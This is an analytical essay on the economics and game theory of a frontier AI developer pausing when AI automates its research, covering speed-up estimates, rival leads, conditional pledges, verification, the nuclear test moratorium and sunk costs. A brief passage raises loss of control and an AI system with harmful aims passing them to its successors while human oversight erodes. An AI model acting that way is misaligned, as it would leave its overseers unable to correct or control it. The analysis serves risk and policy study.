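A company with a million AI researchers would still have to test their ideas on the computers it has. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far research labour can substitute for computing power. In their baseline model the two are good substitutes, so a firm short of computing power could compensate with more research labour. But when they allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, extra researchers added almost nothing without extra computing power.

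The same data support either answer, depending on whether small experiments reliably show what will work at full size. Chan and colleagues find evidence for and against this. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might learn to do it better. But some important inventions, including the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only when a developer trains with a lot of computing power. If that is typical, a developer could automate nearly all of its research and still speed it up only modestly, and G would rise much less than one would expect from the number of AI researchers.

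### What a three-month pause forgoes

A company that pauses gives up progress equal to the length of the pause multiplied by the research speed-up. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, relates the speed-up to the share of work that is automated. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research becomes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. In the table, a month of normal progress is what the company would achieve in a month without AI's help.

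| Share of the work AI does instantly | Research speed-up | Normal progress forgone in three months |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1.2 times | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 2 times | 6 months |
| 80% | 5 times | 15 months |
| 90% | 10 times | 30 months |

Developers who pause for three months give up more progress as more of the research is automated, and most of the increase comes at high levels of automation. Measured at the 2024 pace of progress, going from 17% to 50% automated adds 2.4 months to the loss, while going from 80% to 90% adds 15. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level through a sustained fivefold speed-up of research, and a three-month pause at that speed would give up about 15 months of progress.

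When the company resumes, it works as fast as before, so it reaches each later model three months late, whether the speed-up is 1.2 or 5. It therefore loses three months of income from those models, not 15, though even three months' income may be a great deal if the models are valuable. The full 15 months matters mainly in comparison with a rival that keeps going at the same speed.

How much progress a developer forgoes also depends heavily on what the pledge stops. If AI made research five times as fast, a developer that stopped using AI in its research for three months but let its staff carry on would forgo 12 months of normal progress. It could forgo much less under a waiting period that barred it from using the newest model to improve later ones but let staff keep using the previous model. If the previous model made research four times as fast and the new one would make it five times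 as fast, three months of waiting would forgo only three months of normal progress.

### How much AI research is automated

The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, as Chan and colleagues report from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's models, which may share blind spots with the models whose work they rate. It also measures how much of the work AI leads, and that share can reach a quarter without making a company much faster. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest unaided, research would go 1.35 times as fast, and a three-month pause would forgo about four months of progress at the pace without AI. The true speed-up could be higher, because AI also helps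 with the other 74%, or lower, because AI takes time and people have to check its work.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure counts lines that reached production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude, so it probably misses some of Claude's code. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

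The amount of code written is a poor measure of research, because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before. An October 2025 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, suggested that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician interviewed for Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, thinks Anthropic's figures point to a helpful tool rather than "a great leap".

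The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, since earlier studies found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Even a true fourfold gain in staff productivity would not make progress four times as fast, because experiments take as long as they did before. Informed people disagree widely about how large a productivity gain it would take to double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take about ten times the gain it had observed, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that about fivefold would be enough. In its risk report that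 August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). On that estimate, a three-month pause would have given up between three and six months of progress at the pace without AI.

The tasks that remain may be the hardest to hand over. On a standard test of making training code run faster, Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. But people had set the goal and the measure of success. Anthropic also tested judgement, using 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. Claude proposed a next step for each, and another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the proposal better than the researcher's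 choice 64% of the time. For 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the figure was only about 20%. If people must keep choosing the problems, and that takes a tenth of the original work, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to ten times.

Outsiders can't yet tell how fast Anthropic's research is moving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about it.

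Public benchmarks don't clearly show whether the self-improvement loop has begun, either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. That was well before AI could lead much research, and it coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Faster progress is therefore weak evidence of the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the loop can also begin to amplify itself before anyone sees progress accelerate.

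### Small steps towards the threshold

A pause pledge requires nothing until a model reaches the threshold, but the developer benefits from automation before then. Each new model does a little more of the research and may be a little more dangerous, so none is an obvious place to stop. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the developer is used to the faster pace of research.

A series of small steps can mislead a company when the risk of each is too small to detect. If the company could measure each risk and took only the steps worth taking, the whole series would be worth taking too. Suppose a company is worth 1,000, and each of ten models brings it a gain of 3 but raises the chance of ruin by half a percentage point. Each model then adds an expected loss of 5, which is more than its gain, so it is not worth building. But if the company's tests can't detect a change of less than one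 percentage point, every model appears to bring a gain of 3 at no risk. After ten models the company has gained 30 and taken on an expected loss of 50.

Something similar can happen with a written threshold, because the uncertainty about the speed-up is far larger than the difference one model makes. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later. A company that waits for agreement that it has crossed a threshold may by then have been working beyond it for months.

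Gradual progress gives a developer the chance to stop early, when pausing means giving up less, but an early pause may also achieve less. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks today's models are informative enough that an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk. The benefit of a pause may therefore have grown along with what the developer gives up.

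### The developer's payoff and everyone else's

A developer captures only part of the value it creates. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study estimating that chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than AI companies earn in revenue. Faster research could also bring cures years sooner, though a pause would only delay these benefits. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, both the developer and everyone else could lose everything, but everyone else has far more to lose.

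Suppose that, compared with pausing, continuing leaves a company 100 better off if all goes well and 1,000 worse off if it loses control of its AI. The company breaks even at about a 9% chance of losing control. If the corresponding figures for society are 1,000 and 100,000, society breaks even at about 1%. When the chance is between 1% and 9%, the company gains on average by continuing and society loses.

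A growing payoff makes the company more willing to take risks only if it grows faster than the possible loss. If the gain triples to 300 and the possible loss stays at 1,000, the company will accept up to a 23% chance of losing control. If the possible loss triples too, the limit is 9% again. But Ord expects recursive self-improvement to widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything. That prize could be worth far more than what even a very valuable company already has.

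Automation can also raise the danger directly. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them, while an AI system with harmful aims could pass those aims on to its successors. Faster progress can also make an executive more cautious. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and he gave this as a reason to slow down. However, he proposes pacing development and says explicitly that this does not mean halting training.

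### When the payoff peaks at the threshold

The gain from continuing is likely to be highest around the threshold if the developer sets it close to full automation, r is above 1 and computing power is not a serious limit. Even then, the gain may not fall soon afterwards. Ord describes a likely course in which growth speeds up as AI shortens the generation time, stays high and steady for a while, and then slows as the technology nears some ceiling. A developer that reached full automation would be near the start of the steady stretch. The temptation to resume would last as long as that stretch, so the incentive to continue might be as strong at the end of a short pause as at the start.

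The payoff could also peak earlier. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be best at improving the parts of training where results are easy to check, which could produce a spurt of progress that then stalls. If AI can make a process that accounts for half the cost of training almost free, the total cost falls by nearly half, but the other half remains. A developer might get most of these savings before it reached the threshold. AI could also become much better at designing algorithms without becoming much better at the work customers pay for, so faster research would bring in little extra money. In both cases, a pledge to stop would be easier to keep than one would expect from the speed-up alone.

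A pause can also become more productive as AI improves, if the pledge allows a developer to keep its AI systems working on safety. If they speed up that work fivefold, a three-month pause yields 15 months of safety research at the normal pace. Ord thinks that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, so the pause may yield less. If capabilities work sped up fivefold but safety work only threefold, the developer would forgo 15 months of capabilities progress and get nine months of safety research.

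## How close rivals raise the cost of stopping

A developer that pauses loses some income. If it has competitors, it may also lose customers and staff to a company that kept going, and possibly its place at the front for good. This loss to rivals is R in the stopping condition, and it depends largely on how close the nearest rival is. Economists first studied the effect of that distance in patent races.

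### Why level competitors try hardest

In a patent race, firms spend money on research and the first to make a discovery takes all the profit from it. In 1983 Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole showed that even a tiny lead decides the race if the firms can watch each other closely and the one behind cannot suddenly overtake. The leader can respond to any burst of effort and stay in front, so the follower drops out rather than spend money on a race it would lose. The leader then works at the unhurried pace of a monopolist. But if the follower can overtake, for instance because each firm learns of the other's progress only after a delay, it may stay in, and the firms then compete hardest when they are level.

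Christopher Harris and John Vickers reached a similar result in 1985 for firms that take turns moving towards a finishing line. In 1987 they added luck, so that effort makes progress likely but not certain. They found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap closes.

In a simplified example, two firms compete for a prize of 100, and each is equally likely to make the next breakthrough. Suppose the leader needs one more breakthrough to win and its rival needs two. If the leader makes the next one, it wins 100. If the rival makes it, the firms are level, and the leader's even chance of winning is worth 50. The leader is therefore 50 better off if it makes the next breakthrough than if its rival does.

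| Breakthroughs the firm needs | Breakthroughs its rival needs | What the next breakthrough is worth to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 25 |
| 1 | 2 | 50 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 |
| 3 | 3 | 37.5 |

A firm with a long lead has little to lose by resting. The last three rows also show that tied firms have more at stake as they near the finish. A developer could therefore feel more pressure near the threshold even if no rival has gained on it.

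AI has not been much like a patent race so far, because several companies earn money from comparable models. It would become more like one if Ord is right that recursive self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

### A race in which the winner can cause a disaster

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, adds to the patent race the possibility that the invention kills the competitors. In its model, each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds powerful AI first. That AI is safe with probability equal to the winner's s. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and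 a rival's at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. It will prefer to let the leader win if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

So the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60%.

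Armstrong and his co-authors also found that adding teams can increase the danger. More surprisingly, teams take more risks when they know how capable they and their rivals are, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that openness will make the race safer.

In the model, each team chooses only once, so it cannot pause, see what the others do and then resume. Teams also cannot make agreements, and safety always slows them down. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that safety can also help a company compete. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. But he concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

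### Three months' pause with two months' lead

If a developer is two months ahead of its nearest rival, the rival will reach the developer's present position in two months. If the developer pauses for three months, the rival will catch up after two, and the developer will resume one month behind.

That month is worth 1.2 months of normal progress if AI speeds up research 1.2 times, five months if it speeds it up 5 times, and ten months if it speeds it up 10 times. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so five months of normal progress would be about six points. This conversion is rough because AI was already helping with research during that period. For scale, Epoch AI puts the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about eight points.

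The developer's loss from pausing depends heavily on how near the finish is. In the patent example, a firm that needs one breakthrough while its rival needs two has a 75% chance of winning the prize. If they switch positions, its chance falls to 25%. Losing a month years before the finish would matter much less. The loss could also grow after the pause, because the rival would be using better models for its research.

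A pause of two months or less would have left the developer level with its rivals or still ahead. A leader can therefore use its lead to work on safety. How long it can pause alone without falling behind depends on the length of its lead when it reaches the threshold.

### How close the leading developers are

Some people measure a lead in time, as how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, and others in capability, as the difference between the two developers' scores today. When progress speeds up, a one-month lead becomes a wider gap in capability.

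The time gap between a leader and a follower is hard to measure because companies release models only every few weeks or months, so a follower's new model rarely matches an earlier leader's score exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 notes that comparing it with the leader's model that scored just above or just below it can make the gap look too long or too short. The analyst prefers to fit a smooth line to each side's scores and compare the lines.

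The leading American developers were close together in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, which put Google closer to the front than at any time since February. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous best was 169, so Anthropic led by about four months of progress at the usual rate. On 17 November, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

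A lead that looked like four months had lasted about a week. OpenAI must already have been far along with its new model when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so the five points mostly reflected who published first. Public scores cannot show which company is ahead internally, which is what would matter to a board deciding whether to pause. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up with a usable lead of less than a month.

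Chinese developers are further behind. Since 2023 their models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to a comparison Epoch AI published in January 2026. The gap looks tiny in percentage terms. Stanford University's annual AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported around 3% in October, which it called the lowest on record. China Daily is state media, but the larger problem is that the size of a percentage gap depends on the scoring scale. On Epoch's index, 3% of the top score is about five points, or more than four months of progress.

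By December the gap had widened on at least one index. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the best Chinese model at 47, which was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The gap had been four points in January. Some of the change came from a new version of the test, which gives more weight to complex tasks that a model must complete on its own. But the best American score also rose by seven points in little more than a month, while the best Chinese score rose by one. China is also short of chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

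So the evidence supports only part of the claim that rivals are closest near the threshold. The American leaders were almost level as automation of their research sped up, but the best Chinese developers were probably further behind in December than at the start of the year. This affects what could be done about R, because the rivals to which a developer would lose most by stopping are mostly companies under the same government, which could order all of them to stop at once. If they paused together for three months, a seven-month lead over China would shrink to four months. It might shrink by less if Chinese developers learn partly from American models, since they would have fewer new ones to learn from.

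### Two games that look alike

Axios, like many others, describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops, although both would be better off if both stopped. In an assurance game, each side would rather stop if it were sure the other would, but does not want to stop alone. The two games can differ in only one number, the payoff from continuing while the other side stops.

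| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stops | 3 | 0 |
| Developer continues, prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 |
| Developer continues, assurance game | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the developer's payoff is 5 if it races on while the rival stops, and 3 if both stop. If it believes the rival's promise to stop, it therefore gains by racing on. In the assurance game, racing on alone pays only 2, perhaps because the developer fears what it would build. Stopping alone pays 0, and racing on pays 1 if the rival does too. If the developer thinks the rival will stop with probability p, it expects 3p from stopping and 2p + (1 − p) from continuing, so it should stop if p is at least one half.

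Growing fear of the technology can therefore turn the first game into the second. That makes a joint pause possible but doesn't guarantee one. Two developers that both want to stop will still continue if each thinks the other probably won't stop.

The two games can produce the same behaviour and much the same public statements. They differ in what a developer would do if it knew that everyone else had stopped. Amodei calls pausing AI development both "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because the technology has great benefits. If those states stopped too, only the benefits would remain as a reason not to pause. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

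### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance capabilities faster than anyone could understand or control. They also said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

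The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

The signatories asked for the means to slow down later. They did not ask for a pause or promise to stop anything, and they gave up little by signing, so the statement is weak evidence that any one company would keep a pause pledge. It is more useful in an assurance game, where a developer needs to know that its rivals are worried too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing, and said he would also like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote more bluntly that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

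### Promising to stop if others do

A conditional pledge suits the assurance game because a company that makes one never has to stop alone. But if two companies each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their promises without ever stopping. To avoid this, they need a common date or an event that obliges both to stop together.

The more companies a conditional pledge names, the less likely it is to take effect. If a developer will stop only when four rivals do, and each independently has an 80% chance of stopping, the chance that all four will stop is 41%. That is below the 50% needed in the assurance game above.

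In November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones. Until then, Anthropic would wait only 14 days by itself, as an experiment. The shorter wait may partly reflect caution about an untried rule, but it is presumably also partly due to R. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects to making the longer wait conditional. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever rivals do.

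In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a middle course in which one company stops its largest training runs first and resumes if the others don't follow. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams and move staff to safety work and products. Irving argues that this can be easier than a conditional pledge, which requires executives to judge from ambiguous evidence what their rivals will do. Being able to resume also means the company loses less if it wrongly expects its rivals to follow. If stopping alone is worth 0.5 instead of 0 in the assurance game, the developer needs to be only one-third confident that its rival will follow.

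#### Checking that others have stopped

A developer that relies on its rivals to stop needs to know what they are doing. A large training run uses so many chips that inspectors could probably find it from records of computing and electricity use. They would have more trouble detecting small experiments, or staff quietly using the newest model to design the next one. Amodei therefore wants every leading company to give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, like the access some bank supervisors have at the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the other companies.

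Such checks may encourage companies to take more risks by revealing how close their rivals are, as happens to teams in Armstrong et al.'s model. Evaluators could reduce this problem by reporting whether a company has stopped without revealing how capable its models are.

Verification between countries is harder. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is fairly pessimistic about both domestic regulation and international restraint, but more so about international restraint. It adds that political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world.

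#### The antitrust obstacle

American law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce or develop. In 1969 the government sued the big carmakers for agreeing to delay work on pollution controls, and they settled. An agreement between AI companies to pause would delay dangerous work rather than a protective technology, but a court might still ask why competitors were deciding this among themselves. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

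A company is free to pause alone and tell the public why. It must be more careful about proposing that its rivals do the same, because American regulators have acted against companies for inviting competitors to collude, even when the invitation was public. The safest route is for the government to require the pause or give the companies legal protection. A requirement would also deal with the prisoner's dilemma, since a company that kept going would be breaking the law. But either option makes a conditional pledge depend on politicians as well as rivals.

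### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons from November 1958 to August 1961, without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet government had announced in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, that it would stop and urged the other two to do the same, but they kept testing. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that a worldwide network of monitoring posts could detect all but the smaller explosions. President Eisenhower then offered to stop for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did too. All three countries hurried through more tests that autumn, and the Soviet Union set off two more in the first days of November before it stopped.

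The arrangement lasted longer than its terms required. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to test unless the West did. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The negotiators never agreed on inspections. On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would test again, and it did so two days later. By the end of October it had exploded the largest bomb in history. The United States carried out a small underground test within about two weeks but did not begin a major series of atmospheric tests until the following April. President Kennedy said that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

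The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 worked much like a pair of conditional pledges. It held for nearly three years between the United States and the Soviet Union despite their deep distrust, which is encouraging for AI companies, since they distrust each other less. But the Soviet Union got a head start when it resumed testing, because other countries could detect its tests but had not seen it prepare for them. An AI developer could likewise spend a joint pause collecting data and planning its next training run, so evaluators would need to check for preparations as well as training.

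The countries also had to decide what counted as a test. During the moratorium, American scientists at Los Alamos carried out experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which their government did not count as tests. AI companies could similarly disagree about whether small training runs count. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but left underground testing legal.

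### The dispute over stopping alone

A company can still stop by itself if there is no joint pause. The writer Scott Alexander argued against this in *Against SURA*, which set off a long dispute in November 2026. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that safety-minded companies and countries should stop regardless of what their rivals do, and that worried employees should resign. He supports a pause that everyone joins, which he calls Plan A. In an earlier dialogue, Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, he had made fun of opponents who interpret every proposal for a mutual pause as a proposal to stop alone.

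His fallback is Plan C. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) summarises it as a plan for the safety-minded companies to race to widen their lead over the others, then pause together when AI is about to become dangerously capable and work on making one system safe. They would release that system just before the others catch up. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, rejects the plan, and the two sides disagree about several premises.

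**A global pause would be the best outcome but is unlikely.** Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts this and calls it Alexander's strongest point. If this is right, much of the chance of a good outcome comes from scenarios where the race continues. But a company's decision to stop could change the odds of a global pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes that the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and resume only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race.

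**A company that stops alone loses its lead to less careful companies.** Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees with Alexander. Decker argues that companies can take expensive precautions only if they have a lead and some market power, and that if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, a technology company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) Patent-race theory and the Armstrong model both support his view of the value of a lead. Mowshowitz replies that extreme forms of stopping could damage Plan C, but he expects reasonable ones to help even that plan. Irving thinks Alexander has attacked the weakest version of stopping alone, since a company that resumes when nobody follows gives up much less.

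Mowshowitz argues that racing wastes valuable time, because a company that pushes capabilities forward brings the dangerous point closer. Amodei's admission that the leader speeds up the field supports this argument, as does Harris and Vickers's finding that competitors try harder when they are close. If one of two leaders stopped, the other might slow down too, though it would have less reason to if a third company were close behind.

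**Companies can probably make AI safe under these conditions.** Mowshowitz is unsure. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would probably require an international agreement. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. Much of the dispute depends on this premise, because a small lead is worth protecting if a few months of careful work would make AI safe, but is worth little if the work takes a decade.

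**Joining the race is not wrong in itself.** Alexander offers two comparisons for a company that keeps going. One is Ukraine, which he would not ask to surrender, and the other is a nuclear power that keeps its weapons while its enemies have them. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes that reply and instead compares the company to a militia that plans to overthrow a government before the drug cartels can, and then to restore democracy. A government that had defeated the cartels would hardly reward the militia. The analogies differ over whether the careful company is defending people or endangering them, so they mostly restate the disagreement about safety. Buterin's broader objection is that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did, whereas anyone who believes they are the good side can use the argument for Plan C.

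**Resignations and warnings may not help bring about a pause.** Alexander thinks SURA harms even the chances of Plan A, while Mowshowitz thinks people who leave leading companies and plainly raise the alarm do some good. Both views are hard to test because a resignation can move public opinion but also leave the company with fewer cautious staff.

Plan C relies on safety-minded companies keeping a promise to stop later, when they may have the most to gain from continuing and face the most pressure from rivals. It also requires them to cooperate after years of competing. Buterin warns that the plan could breed mistrust between them, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). Alexander accepts that they might fail to agree. In that case, a company could pause only for as long as its lead lasted, and if CA23's estimate is right, Anthropic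 would have less than a month to make a dangerous model safe.

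## How past investment and present obligations bear on the choice

A developer that reaches the threshold will have spent many billions of dollars on data centres, chips and salaries. That money is gone whether or not the company stops, so the amount spent is not a reason to continue. Similarly, someone who has built half a bridge should finish it if a whole bridge is worth more than the second half will cost, and otherwise abandon it, regardless of what the first half cost.

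This objection is correct, and it is why the stopping condition leaves out money already spent. But past spending can still affect the decision through its consequences. The executives who approved it may feel they have to justify it. The data centres now exist, so using them costs little extra. The company still owes payments under contracts it signed years ago. And shareholders, including staff who own stock, expect a return. The executives' urge to justify themselves is an error, but even a perfectly rational board would have to take account of the other three.

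### The sunk-cost error

Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer showed in 1985 that people readily let past spending sway their decisions. They asked students to imagine running a company that had completed 90% of a $10 million project to develop a plane invisible to radar when a rival began selling a better one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last $1 million. Another group of 60 decided whether to put $1 million into such a plane with the same rival on the market but no earlier spending, and only 10 said yes.

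This comparison does not separate the money already spent from closeness to completion, and a nearly finished plane may seem a better prospect than one nobody has started. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland separated the two influences in 1993 and found that closeness to completion mattered a great deal, while the amount already spent hardly mattered. Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment that avoids the problem. They randomly assigned 60 people buying season tickets at a university theatre to pay full price or receive a discount. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price went to about 4.1 plays on average, and those with a discount went to about 3.3. The difference disappeared in the second half.

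Later studies have found a weaker and less consistent sunk-cost effect. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues asked more than 6,000 people whether they would go to a football match on a freezing day. People were somewhat keener to go if they imagined having paid for the ticket than if it had been free. But when Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro sold water purifier to households in Zambia and gave some buyers a surprise discount, those who paid more were no more likely to use it.

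Barry Staw studied a related error in 1976, the tendency to put more money into a failing project to justify having chosen it. He had 240 business students allocate research funds to one of two divisions of a company, then told them how it had performed and gave them another $20 million to divide. Students who had picked a division themselves and then learned that it had done badly gave it about $13 million, compared with around $9 million in the other groups. Later evidence has also been mixed. In 1993 Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek found little sign of the effect in seven comparisons with 365 people. But when Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 Californian banks for nine years, they found that banks wrote off more bad loans after their senior managers had changed, as one would expect if managers protect their own past decisions.

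This research applies only loosely to a pause pledge. The students in Staw's study were defending an investment that had gone wrong, whereas a developer at the threshold has a model that works extremely well. Escalation seems more likely if the models are impressive but the income from them is disappointing. The same tendency could also help a developer keep its pledge, because an executive who has spent years telling the public that the company would stop has that decision to justify too.

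### Why one more training run is cheap

Suppose a training run needs $300 million of computing and $30 million of staff time, and would bring in $200 million. A developer that had to rent the computers for the run would lose $130 million, so it would not train the model. A developer that has already committed to paying for the computers would spend only another $30 million, so it would be $170 million better off training the model than if it didn't.

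Neither developer has made a mistake. The second developer's earlier commitment changed which choice is best, just as houses on a flood plain can make a dam worth building.

The run is cheap, though, only if the computers would otherwise sit idle. If customers would pay $250 million for the same computing time, the developer gives up that income by training and is better off serving them. Spare capacity therefore creates the most pressure to keep training when customers are scarce. Customers were not scarce in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic would need even more computing than the enormous amount it had already ordered.

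### What idle computers cost each month

A company with a fixed contract, such as a ten-year one, pays for its computers whether it pauses or not. The contract still affects the choice, because it takes away the saving the company would get from pausing if it rented by the month. That lost saving is I in the stopping condition.

Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first six months of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). That is about $1.6 billion a month. The company rents most of its computing capacity from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and must pay for much of it even if it goes unused.

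A pause would not waste all of this. Most pledges would allow some research to continue, including safety research, and some of the computers could serve customers instead. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers over the same six months, or $0.4 billion a month. If customers' use grew in line with revenue, which rose 45% in the third quarter by Mowshowitz's account, serving them could take up almost another $0.2 billion a month by the end of a three-month pause. Anthropic might be able to rent out some of the remaining capacity. The table relies on two guesses: that the pledge allows a quarter of the research to continue, and that Anthropic could rent out half of the remaining capacity at 70% of what it pays.

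| | Billions of dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Computing bill for research | 1.6 |
| Research that the pledge allows | −0.4 |
| Capacity moved to Anthropic's own customers | −0.2 |
| Rent from other users | −0.35 |
| Unavoidable waste | 0.65 |

On these figures, a three-month pause would waste about $2 billion of computing. If the company could neither rent out the capacity nor use it to serve customers, the waste would be $3.6 billion. An operator that owned its data centre would save most of the electricity by switching the machines off, but would still pay interest on its loans while its chips went out of date.

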